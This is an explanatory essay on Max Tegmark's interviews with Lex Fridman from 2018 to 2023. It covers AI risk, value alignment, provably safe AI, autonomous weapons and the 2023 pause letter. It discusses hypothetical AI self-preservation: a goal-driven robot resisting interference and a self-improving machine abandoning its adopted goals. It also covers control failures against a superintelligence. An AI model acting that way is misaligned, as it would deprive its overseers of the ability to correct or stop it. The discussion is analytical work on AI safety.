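# Max Tegmark's conversations with Lex Fridman, 2018 to 2023

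## The first conversation, 2018: build AI that empowers people

Max Tegmark, born in Stockholm in 1967, is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent about 25 years on cosmology, then moved in the 2010s to machine learning and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2014 he and four others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Elon Musk gave it $10 million the following year (Wiggers, 2018, *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*). Between 2018 and 2023 Tegmark gave three long interviews to Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and podcaster at MIT. He did not ask for a pause in AI development in the first interview, but by the last he had helped launch an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest models.

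Tegmark had published *Life 3.0*, a book about what advanced AI could do to life on Earth and beyond, in August 2017, before that first interview. The title refers to the last of three stages of life, which he explained in *Life 3.0*, an episode of the podcast Ask Biologist. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, cannot learn within its lifetime. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn, which Tegmark compares to installing new software. His example is learning English as a native Swedish speaker. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign its body as well as its mind.

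Fridman recorded the conversation for an MIT course on artificial general intelligence, 6.S099. The page for Tenenbaum's guest lecture, *Building machines that see, learn, and think like people* (2018), describes the course as an engineering approach to possible research paths toward human-level intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, Stephen Wolfram and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, are also among the speakers in MIT's *Lectures on Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI*. The Lex Fridman Podcast's audio feed gives the date as 26 August 2018, but Summify's *Lex Fridman*, an outside index of the YouTube channel, dates the video 19 April 2018, between a course lecture on 20 March and Sutskever's talk on 25 April. April is almost certainly right for the video, and the audio presumably followed later. When Tegmark returned to the podcast in 2021, Fridman called the earlier conversation episode number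 one.

### Intelligence, and the change Tegmark expects to matter most

Tegmark had sat on a panel of AI experts who could not agree on what intelligence is. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, he defined it as the ability to accomplish complex goals, without mentioning consciousness or brains. He told Fridman that he and the water bottle on the table consist of the same kinds of quarks and differ only in the pattern of information processing, so no law of physics prevents a very intelligent machine. He also didn't think engineers had to copy the brain first. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, used one very simple kind of artificial neuron, while the brain has dozens of kinds, and people built aeroplanes long before they built a mechanical bird.

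Under this definition, no single number can measure intelligence, because goals differ. In 2018, machines already beat people at chess, Go and multiplying large numbers, but none could match a child's range of abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do every cognitive task as well as a human can, and superintelligence is a machine that can do them all far better. Tegmark expected large changes once machines could do most jobs, and a much larger one once they surpassed people at AI research, even if people were still better at some other tasks, such as knitting.

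Tegmark reasoned that human researchers set the pace of AI development, and a new release typically takes them years. If Google could replace 40,000 engineers with 40,000 equivalent pieces of software, he saw no reason for the next release to take years, and each generation of machines could then help build its successor. The mathematician I.J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" decades earlier. Tegmark claimed only that progress could in principle go much faster. That caution seems right, because the software would still have to wait for experiments to run and for factories to make chips. He therefore placed the interesting threshold somewhat below "better at everything", at the point where machines beat people at AI programming and at learning in general, since they could then acquire any other skill by studying.

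### Competence with the wrong goals

In his argument about risk, Tegmark disagreed with people who assume that an AGI would fear death and compete for dominance as animals do. He thought that evolution gave us those instincts, while a designer can choose from a far larger space of possible minds. A mind that backed itself up every five minutes, for example, might regard a plane crash as the loss of five minutes. He also disagreed with people who conclude that there is nothing to worry about because engineers can leave the instincts out, and he answered them with an argument he credited to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk.

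A very intelligent machine with an open-ended goal will break that goal into subgoals, and one of these will almost always be to stay in working order, because a broken machine accomplishes nothing. Tegmark's example is a robot that goes out to buy food and cook an Italian dinner. If someone mugs it on the way, it has a reason to run or fight back even though it doesn't fear death, because otherwise it can't make the dinner. With a more ambitious goal, it would also have a reason to acquire resources. Both behaviours can follow from a harmless instruction that didn't ask for them.

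Tegmark defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. He argued that if a human and a machine that is more intelligent in every way have conflicting goals, the machine will achieve its own, even without malice. His example was a kind of rhinoceros that humans had recently driven to extinction, not because they hated rhinos but because they had other goals and were more intelligent. He therefore stressed value alignment, which means making a powerful system's goals match those of the people it affects. He also pointed out that every two-year-old lives among far more intelligent beings, and that this usually goes well because parents want what is good for the child.

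The dinner robot example makes a good case that a harmless instruction can produce unwanted behaviour, but intelligence in Tegmark's sense is not enough to produce it. He called AlphaZero quite intelligent but said it cannot fear being turned off, because it has no concept of that. The subgoal of self-preservation appears only in a machine that represents itself as part of the world and can foresee its own breakdown. The animal and family examples show how much depends on the attempt to give machines good goals, but not how often engineers who make that attempt will fail, because rhinos did not design humans and toddlers do not design their parents.

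### Kindergarten ethics, and whose values

Fridman asked how hard it would be to write human values down for a machine. Tegmark separated the question of whose goals a machine should have from the technical problem of getting it to adopt and keep them, which he returned to at length in 2021. He refused to wait for a consensus on whose goals to use, and wanted engineers to start with "kindergarten ethics", the rules that practically everybody already accepts.

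His main example was the Germanwings crash, in which the co-pilot Andreas Lubitz killed more than 100 people by flying his airliner into the Alps. Lubitz only had to tell the autopilot to change altitude, and the computer complied even though it had maps and a GPS position. Tegmark blamed laziness, since no maker or passenger of an airliner ever wants it to hit a mountain. An aircraft could reject such a command, perhaps lock the cockpit door, and fly to the nearest airport. He proposed something similar for cars and trucks, after several attacks in which drivers had run down pedestrians. He granted that some attackers would find a way around the block, but said most lack the technical skill. He also thought that starting with the easy cases would get people into the habit of discussing what else to build in.

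This is an appealing place to start, but it is easier than the problem it is meant to lead up to. An engineer can define "Do not fly into terrain" in terms of altitude and a map, but most human values can't be defined that way. The proposal is also in tension with the dinner robot example, where the worry was that a machine would resist people in order to finish its task. Tegmark now wants a machine that overrules the person at the controls. Both positions can be reasonable, but designers would then have to decide when a machine may refuse and what happens when its sensors are wrong, which are much harder questions than kindergarten ethics.

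Tegmark did not want to leave it to "tech nerds like myself" to decide whose values should count. If society declined to discuss the question and somebody built AGI anyway, he said, the choice would fall to "a bunch of dudes in some tech company", whose skill at programming gives them no special insight into human happiness. When Fridman pressed him on whether a worldwide agreement was feasible, Tegmark replied that refusing to try was the surest way to fail, but he did not describe how to reach one.

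### Are we alone?

The interview had opened with a question about extraterrestrial life, and Tegmark's answer explains much of his urgency about the other topics. He guessed that humans are the only beings in our universe who have developed advanced technology. He defined "our universe" as the sphere from which light has had time to reach us in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang.

Nobody knows how likely such a civilisation is to arise on a given planet. Tegmark argued that it cannot be very likely, because the Milky Way has over a billion Earth-like planets, many of them billions of years older than ours, and there is little sign that anyone has visited. Beyond that, he proposed treating odds of one in a hundred, one in 10^10 and one in 10^20 as equally plausible. Rarer civilisations are farther apart, so the distance to our nearest neighbour is equally likely to be around 10^16 metres,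 10^17, 10^18 and so on. If they were much closer than 10^16 metres, about one light-year, we would have noticed them or they would have noticed us. If they are farther than roughly 10^26 metres, they are outside the observable universe. That leaves only the ten powers of ten in between, where we could in principle see them.

Probability can't be spread evenly over infinitely many powers of ten, so the range has to stop somewhere. The table shows how the chance of a neighbour inside the observable universe depends on where it stops. The calculations are ours, not Tegmark's. The last column excludes the whole Milky Way, about 10^21 metres across, which seems fair if one takes the absence of visitors as seriously as Tegmark did.

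| Farthest distance considered | Chance of a neighbour, nothing nearer than 10^16 m | Chance of a neighbour, nothing nearer than 10^21 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 m | 100% | 100% |
| 10^36 m | 50% | 33% |
| 10^56 m | 25% | 14% |
| 10^116 m | 10% | 5% |

So "probably alone" follows only if one takes extremely small odds seriously. With planets spread evenly through space, putting the nearest neighbour ten times farther away requires odds a thousand times smaller, so moving it from 10^26 to 10^36 metres requires odds 10^30 times smaller. The answer reverses if one spreads belief evenly over the odds themselves instead of over their powers of ten, up to odds that would put the neighbour at 10^16 metres. The chance that the neighbour is within 10^17 metres is then 99.9 per cent. Hardly anyone would defend that assumption for a number we know so little about, but the observations are the same in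 both cases, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior.

Tegmark thought it prudent to act as if the future of life might depend on us, "just in case", and warned against a Star Trek picture in which other civilisations rescue us after a nuclear war. This conclusion requires only a modest chance that we are alone, much lower than his estimate. He also cheered whenever NASA failed to find life on Mars. Something stops dead matter from turning into civilisations that settle the cosmos. If the hard step was an early one, such as the first ribosome (the cell's machinery for making proteins), we have already passed it, but if simple life is common, the obstacle may still be ahead.

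### Goals before risks

The interview was mostly cheerful despite the size of the stakes. Tegmark thought panic was useless even when the threat was real, and he wanted people to decide what future they would like before looking at the obstacles. He compared this to career advice. A student who can talk only about getting cancer or being run over by a truck will end up a hypochondriac, so she should first work out where she wants to go and then plan around the dangers. The benefits he had in mind ranged from curing diseases that doctors now call incurable to spreading life through the cosmos for billions of years. He also warned that without better technology, an asteroid or a supervolcano would wipe us out sooner or later. He summed up by saying that people should aspire to build AGI that "doesn't overpower us, but that empowers us".

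He was more critical of the companies. On discussion panels, he said, the people from industry always said there was nothing to worry about, and only academics voiced concern. He recalled Upton Sinclair's quip that it is hard to make a man believe something when his income depends on not believing it. Speaking from his own experience and without naming anyone, he said that many people at the companies were as worried as anyone in private, but no chief executive wanted to be quoted next to a picture of the Terminator.

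### The Fermat forecast

Tegmark made few checkable predictions. He gave no date of his own for AGI, and reported only that perhaps half of AI researchers expected it within decades while the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected it to take centuries. His answer to a question about mathematical discovery is more useful. Fridman had described how Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is larger than two. The problem had stood for more than 350 years, and Wiles stared at his finished proof for twenty minutes in disbelief. Fridman asked what an AI would need to have a moment like that.

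Tegmark treated whether the machine would feel anything as a separate question, about consciousness. He took a middle position, that some information processing comes with experience and some does not, and he thought science should look for the equation that distinguishes them. He thought engineers could probably build AGI without the answer. But his worst nightmare, "a play for empty benches", was a future full of brilliant machines that experience nothing.

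Whether a machine could find the proof at all depends on its intelligence. He said a machine that could "independently come up with that level of proofs" would probably be quite close to AGI.

Eight years later, AI is solving major open problems in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces six months of this progress. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the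 points where a certain function equals zero. Its truth tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already formalised it, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

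So AI has reached the level of difficulty Tegmark named. Whether it proved the Riemann hypothesis "independently" is less clear. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, *Quanta Magazine* contrasts those months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *Quanta* counts 377 of these results and Williams counts 706. They come much closer to being independent work, though few of them can have the standing of Fermat's Last Theorem.

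It is unclear whether AI is therefore close to AGI. Williams leaves open the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Tegmark's definition gives that doubt some support, since it treats intelligence as many abilities rather than one. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he calls the Riemann hypothesis the warning sign that people had most often named in advance. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI.

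The two readings are compatible. Proofs are unusually easy to check, which is a reason not to assume that a machine that succeeds in number theory can also plan a wedding. Much AI research is also easy to check. If the forecast is about a machine that can do everything people can, the proofs of 2026 do not settle it. The forecast looks considerably better if it is judged by the lower threshold that Tegmark found more interesting in 2018, the point where machines overtake people at AI research.

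## The second conversation, January 2021: understand AI, but do not slow it down

Tegmark returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2021, for episode 155, and this time he described a research programme. Some colleagues had wondered whether he had lost his mind when he moved from physics to machine learning, but the US National Science Foundation had since given $20 million over five years to a centre for AI and physics at MIT and neighbouring universities.

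Tegmark was impressed by recent AI systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, and the language model GPT-3, but it bothered him that nobody fully understood how they worked. He thought most of the harm automation had done so far came from misplaced trust. Boeing's engineers had not understood the simple automatic system in the 737 Max as well as they thought, and people died. The trading firm Knight Capital switched on software that lost $10 million a minute for 44 minutes.

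### Two routes to AGI

Tegmark saw two strategies in industry. One was to build ever larger neural networks, with more hardware and more data, until they were as smart as people, without finding out how they worked. He called this reckless. If humanity built AGI and still had no clue how it worked, he saw "at least 50% chance we're going to be extinct before too long". Some twenty minutes later he said there was "about a 50% chance if we take the dumb route" that humanity would be extinct this century.

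Both statements apply only if the world took that route. Tegmark did not say how likely that was, so they don't give an overall probability of extinction. He also did not derive the number, so it is better read as a strong warning than as a calculation. When Fridman asked whether he meant accidents or deliberate misuse, Tegmark said both, and invited listeners to picture their least favourite leader controlling a very powerful AI.

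He called the alternative "intelligible intelligence". Engineers would still train a neural network, then use other techniques to work out what it was doing and turn it into something equally capable that people understood.

Tegmark thought neural networks were powerful because they are differentiable. Some of his colleagues suspected that the power came from their being inscrutable, which he thought was nonsense. A network has millions of adjustable numbers, and a small change to one changes the output only slightly, so a computer can measure whether the change helped and keep adjusting. Changing a random letter in a Python program usually breaks it. If Tegmark is right, engineers need a network to find a solution but don't have to include one in the finished product.

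### AI Feynman

Tegmark's best evidence was AI Feynman, a program from his group that recovers formulas from data. For a physics formula with six inputs, a spreadsheet might have six columns of random input values and a seventh column calculated from the formula. The task, called symbolic regression, is to find the formula from the spreadsheet alone. It quickly gets hard because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With ten symbols to choose from, there are 10^20 strings of twenty symbols.

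AI Feynman first trains a neural network to predict the seventh column. The network can also make predictions for inputs that aren't in the spreadsheet, so the program can test the still-unknown formula in ways the data alone would not allow. Suppose the formula gives the force between two objects on a line. If adding the same amount to both positions never changes the network's prediction, only the distance between the objects matters, and that distance can replace the two positions. If the formula is a sum of two parts with no variables in common, the program can solve each part separately. Two searches through strings of ten symbols cover 2 × 10^10 candidates, instead of the 10^20 in a single search through strings of twenty. The program keeps splitting the problem until the pieces are easy to solve.

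*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) tested the method on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The method found all of them, while earlier publicly available software found 71. On a harder set of physics problems, it raised the best success rate from 15 to 90 per cent. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) made the method far more tolerant of noisy data.

Johannes Kepler took four years to discover from observations of Mars that its orbit is an ellipse, and Tegmark told Fridman that the program could do the same in an hour. The comparison understates Kepler's achievement. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) reports that researchers used AI Feynman to recover the orbital equation of Mars from Kepler's own tables, but only after building some knowledge of physics into the procedure. It adds that automated symbolic regression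 still relies on experts to prepare the data and, above all, to choose the coordinates. For Mars, that meant placing the Sun at the centre, which was a large part of the original discovery.

Tegmark was optimistic that the method would work outside physics, because people do something similar. Galileo could presumably catch an apple as a child, as a dog can catch a ball, and as an adult he wrote down the parabola it follows. He could not have written down how he recognised his father's face, though. The laws in Feynman's lectures are short, but there may be no short description of what a network has to know to write good English.

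### Provably safe AI

If people can turn a network's knowledge into ordinary code, they can also prove things about the code. Tegmark wanted proofs that nobody could hack a moving car, for example. He said one could prove mathematically that an operating system from research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was unhackable. He almost certainly meant seL4. His claim is a little too strong, since the proof covers only the core of the system and assumes the hardware works as designed. He did not ask for proofs of everything. A carmaker could physically separate the computer that drives from the one that plays music, and verify only the first.

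Such proofs take experts a great deal of work, and Tegmark hoped machine learning would do it for them. He argued that this would be safe because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. With ten options for each symbol, there are 10^1,000 strings a thousand symbols long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and almost none of them proves the theorem. But a computer can check a given string by going through it once and testing each step. A program to do this needs only about 300 lines of Python, according to Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025). So people can use a proof from an AI they neither understand nor trust, as long as they trust the checker. His example in 2021 was an imaginary podcast guest who claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. When Alpöge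 released an actual proof in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) turned this hope into a programme, which they called the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They still counted on better tools for understanding networks, but no longer depended on them entirely, because even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply a proof that an action is safe before being allowed to act. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) argued that guardrails which merely try to prevent harm would not stop a superintelligent adversary, and that he wanted the laws of physics to make the harm impossible.

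The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel had already doubted that anyone could do this. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his objection that a proof about the real world depends on the physics it assumes, which may change, and that a design simple enough to prove safe might need an infeasible amount of computing power. A proof also shows only that a program meets its written specification, which can be hard to get right. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. A rule like "never help anyone start a pandemic" is much harder to specify than sorting.

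Proofs about ordinary software have advanced considerably since 2021. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave language models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof that it was correct. A checker tested each answer and returned any error messages, and the models usually had five attempts. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the proof checker automates less of the work. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. However, most of the tasks involved a single function, and a few of the specifications in a sample had the empty-list problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) pairs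 the benchmark with a second one that tests proofs inside an existing code repository, which is closer to what engineers need.

By November 2025 Tegmark no longer wanted anyone to deploy the most powerful networks. He wanted the networks to convert what they had learned into verified code, which people would run instead. He granted that humans can write down only a modest fraction of what they know, and cats none of it, but he conjectured that the fraction grows with intelligence. The conjecture is an answer to the problem of Galileo's father's face, but he offered no evidence for it in the talk. In practice, his group was working on a smaller project, verifying the messaging app Signal.

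A British programme with similar aims has also narrowed its focus. ARIA, the UK's research agency for high-risk projects, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems, because general ones had improved so quickly, and would build a broader set of mathematical tools instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has focused since May 2026 on those tools and their use in cybersecurity. This work is useful, and Goertzel's objections hardly apply to it, but a verified messaging app is still far from a verified AGI. Meanwhile, the companies took the approach that scared Tegmark. In the 2025 talk, he described them as racing to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it.

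### Understand, adopt, retain

Tegmark divided value alignment into three unsolved problems: making machines understand our goals, adopt them, and retain them. The Germanwings autopilot from the first conversation illustrates the first problem, since it did not understand what its passengers wanted.

A child can understand a goal without adopting it, but for some years children are both old enough to understand their parents and young enough to be shaped by them. Tegmark worried that a machine's intelligence might grow so fast that it passed through this stage before anyone could shape its goals. A machine might also fail to retain the goals it had adopted. His own children had once loved Lego, which now sat unused in the basement, and a machine that kept improving itself might likewise abandon the goal of looking after humanity.

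This division has held up well. Language models have since solved much of the problem of understanding, and any current chatbot can explain why an airliner should not fly into a mountain. That does little to solve the other two problems, because it is possible to understand someone's goals without sharing them, as a con man does with his victim.

Fridman asked which approach to alignment looked best, and suggested brain implants or Stuart Russell's idea of machines that stay uncertain about what people want. Tegmark said he didn't know. He said the Manhattan Project tried four methods of enriching uranium because no one knew which would work, and he wanted to fund alignment research the same way. If nothing worked and people went ahead anyway, he thought humanity would probably go extinct this century.

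Even a complete technical solution would only make machines obey their owners, so Tegmark applied the idea of alignment to companies and governments too. He began with genes, which "aligned" human brains by making food and sex enjoyable, though people later got around this by inventing diet cola and birth control. Societies likewise created companies because they are useful, and made laws to keep them useful, such as those that send a grocer to prison for selling poisoned food. But a company that exists to make a profit has a reason to get around those laws. He said that railroad companies in Massachusetts had bigger budgets than the state in the late 1800s, until Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against monopolies restored the balance. Countries also need incentives not to harm the rest of the world.

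Fridman took some comfort from this history, because societies always seemed to correct themselves at the last minute. Tegmark replied that earlier disasters had been local. When one society collapsed, others could resettle the land, but nobody would resettle the planet. The history is also a limited guide to AI because Roosevelt could break up monopolies only while the federal government was stronger than they were. No institution would be stronger than a superintelligence, so its goals would have to be right beforehand.

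### News feeds

Tegmark said that people who worried about a future Terminator should look first at two more urgent threats. One was the effect of machine learning on news. The robots, he said, were mostly not coming to kill us: "They're coming to hack us." Facebook, Google and other companies had trained algorithms to keep people watching advertisements for as long as possible, and the content that did this best provoked anger and resentment, whether or not it was true. He did not think the companies had intended the damage, and he thought Donald Trump had exploited these conditions rather than created them.

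Tegmark's response was Improve the News, a free website without advertising that he had built on nights and weekends during the pandemic. Algorithms classified articles, and readers moved sliders to choose what they saw. One slider ran from left to right, and another from establishment to anti-establishment sources. He included the second because he thought the large outlets on both sides sometimes made the same mistake, as they had over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. A third let readers choose more nuanced writing. He worried less about outright falsehoods than about omissions. For example, one side covered the Trump family's finances and the other the Biden family's, so the site let readers who disliked corruption see both.

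Tegmark cited work by the MIT professor David Rand suggesting that people are interested in opposing views if someone presents them respectfully. That makes the site worth offering, but a reader still has to visit it and move the slider, while a social media feed requires no effort. Tegmark hoped only to "plant a little seed". He later discussed the project at length in 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. The site later took the name Verity and remains tiny compared with the feeds it was meant to counter.

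### Cheap autonomous weapons

The other urgent threat was autonomous weapons. Tegmark called 2020 their best marketing year ever, because drones had proved decisive in Libya and in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. People still piloted most of these drones remotely, but armies had good reasons to remove the pilot, since an enemy can jam a radio link and a distant pilot reacts late. Tegmark was not a pacifist and accepted remote-controlled drones, but he objected to letting algorithms decide whom to kill, because a machine will apply whatever definition of a bad guy its owner gives it. He was also glad that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had been on duty instead of an obedient AI when a false warning of five American missiles came in. Petrov decided, largely on gut instinct, not to escalate it.

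He was more worried about the price of autonomous weapons. A drone the size and cost of a smartphone could hunt for a particular face or skin colour, and terrorists could buy it as easily as armies. His model for stopping this was the ban on biological weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson told him he had persuaded President Nixon to support a ban by arguing that America did not want a $500 weapon of mass destruction that all its enemies could afford. By the same logic, Tegmark said, even a rule that autonomous weapons must cost at least $10 million would be a huge win for the superpowers.

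Tegmark answered the objection that states would cheat with Meselson's argument that inspectors don't have to catch everyone. A country with nuclear weapons gains little from a secret drone programme, so even a 5 per cent chance of exposure might put it off, and stigma is a further deterrent. Tegmark admitted that there had been a fair bit of cheating on the bioweapons ban, but he knew of deaths from only two incidents in fifty years, an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union and the anthrax letters in the United States.

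The comparison is weaker than he made it sound. The Sverdlovsk anthrax came from a secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran for years after signing the ban, so the risk of exposure did not deter the Soviets. Armies had also never found much use for germs, whereas drones had just proved decisive in a war, so a government that gave them up would be giving up a weapon it wanted.

Tegmark expected the arms race to start or stop in 2021. In November 2026 governments were still arguing over whether to negotiate. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, gives the count halfway through a Geneva conference on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The convention works by consensus, however, so any state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes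 how the text became weaker during the last night. At two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both terms were gone because Russia had objected, and states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal force they left open. Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

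His argument had relied on the great powers seeing that a ban was in their own interest. Instead, Russia and the United States did the most to weaken the text. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

### More safety research, at full speed

Tegmark told Fridman that, in general, "we should not try to slow down the technology" but should greatly increase spending on safety research. Only a minuscule fraction of the billions going into AI went to safety. He was annoyed that the National Science Foundation, which had just funded several AI institutes, had given the money for a planned safety institute to people studying oceans and climate.

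Tegmark opposed slowing AI down even though he saw a 50 per cent chance of extinction on one path. This was partly because he wanted AI development to move towards intelligible intelligence, and still expected enormous benefits from getting there. The other reason was timing. He said AGI "might take decades", and the century had 79 years left. He thought alignment might be the hardest problem humanity had ever tried to solve, so researchers had to start at once, not the night before "some people who've had too much Red Bull switch it on".

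More money for safety could well be enough if AGI is decades away, but it might not be if AGI is only a few years away, because money cannot speed up every kind of research. The choice would then be between slowing down and accepting the risk. Tegmark's position in 2021 therefore depended on a forecast of when AGI would arrive, and he was unsure of that forecast. A little over two years later, he was asking for a pause.

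## The third conversation, April 2023: the case for a pause

Tegmark returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2023, for episode 371. He still guessed that humans were alone in the observable universe, but he now expected to meet an alien intelligence soon, because people were about to build one. He had also dropped his opposition to slowing AI down. The Future of Life Institute had published its open letter a few weeks earlier.

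He explained the change as part of a "wisdom race" between the growing power of AI and the wisdom with which people manage it. The institute had originally hoped to win the race by making that wisdom grow faster. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a clip from the episode, he said that AI's capabilities had grown faster than many people expected, while policy and technical safety research had moved more slowly. Many safety researchers had counted on language models falling short of AGI, so that engineers would have to build something easier to understand. Tegmark was still confident that people could build such systems, but he thought companies were approaching AGI faster without them.

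GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was a large part of the reason. Information flows through its neural network in one direction, through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of logical steps before it produces each word. A brain has loops that let it go over the same thought again. Tegmark was amazed at how well GPT-4 reasoned without them. Researchers who looked inside such models also found them clumsy. For example, a model might use a huge grid of numbers to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, when a small database entry would do. Tegmark called these systems "the minimum viable intelligence" and concluded that a few simple fixes could bring large gains.

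That was a good guess. From 2024, companies made large gains by training models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The text a model has already written becomes input for what it writes next, which gives it a kind of loop without a new design.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Other AI research could continue. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and a government moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also listed longer-term measures,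 including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

Fridman read out a slightly different request from the one in the letter. His words came from the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which mentions a six-month pause, without "at least", on models "larger" than GPT-4. A larger model is not necessarily more powerful, since a better-designed model can be both smaller and more capable. The institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power. This is easy to measure, but the limit would have to be lowered as methods improved.

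Fridman also told listeners that the letter had 50,000 signatures, including those of 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors. The last two figures match the FAQs, but the letter's page shows 31,810 signatures, even years later. The institute admitted that people had added false names in the first days, and unverified signatures may account for the difference.

### Why no laboratory stops alone

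Tegmark said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had both acknowledged great risks and wanted to slow down once AI became scary, but that commercial pressure pushed them to move faster than they liked. He did not think the heads of the companies were villains. A chief executive who stopped alone would lose ground to competitors, and the shareholders could replace that person.

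Tegmark called this trap Moloch. The name comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that is linked on the podcast's episode page. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for competition that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains by catching more, but everyone loses when the fish run out. Tegmark thought social media had fallen into the same trap, because a company with "a less creepy algorithm" would have lost revenue to its rivals.

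The table shows the trap for two laboratories, A and B. The numbers are ours, and higher numbers are better for A. In the third column, AI carries no risk of catastrophe. In the fourth, if either laboratory races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to everybody.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff without the risk | A's average payoff with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 3 | 3 |
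| Race | Pause | 5 | −5.5 |
| Pause | Race | 0 | −10 |
| Race | Race | 1 | −9.1 |

Without the risk, racing is better for A whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1. Each would prefer the 3 they'd get if both paused, but neither can get it by pausing alone.

Tegmark argued that this picture leaves out the most important fact, which is that the first laboratory to build AGI wins nothing if nobody can control it. He repeated the point in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), saying that the contest "isn't an arms race; it's a suicide race". The fourth column partly supports him. If B pauses, A now does far better by pausing too, so an agreement to pause would hold without enforcement, provided that both sides believed in the danger and could see that the other had stopped.

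But if A expects B to race anyway, A still does slightly better by racing. The catastrophe is equally likely either way, and if it doesn't happen, A gets a share of the market. So even a laboratory that is frightened of AGI may keep building it, as long as it thinks its own work adds little to the total risk. Public pressure on every company at once might solve this problem of trust. Tegmark hoped the letter would provide that pressure and help leaders who wanted to slow down justify doing so.

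The table also shows why the argument can't persuade everyone. With these numbers, racing against a rival that has paused is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2 per cent. For someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand, racing is not a trap, and a pause only gives up a lead. A good part of the dispute about the race is therefore about how dangerous AGI is, which the Moloch argument doesn't settle.

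It is hard to know how many leaders wanted to stop. In Globeistan's *AI-focused tech firms locked in ‘race to the bottom’, warns MIT professor*, a repost of a *Guardian* interview given six months after the letter, Tegmark said that many had privately told him they wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". They may well have meant it, but they risked nothing by saying so in private, and it let them blame the competition for what they were doing.

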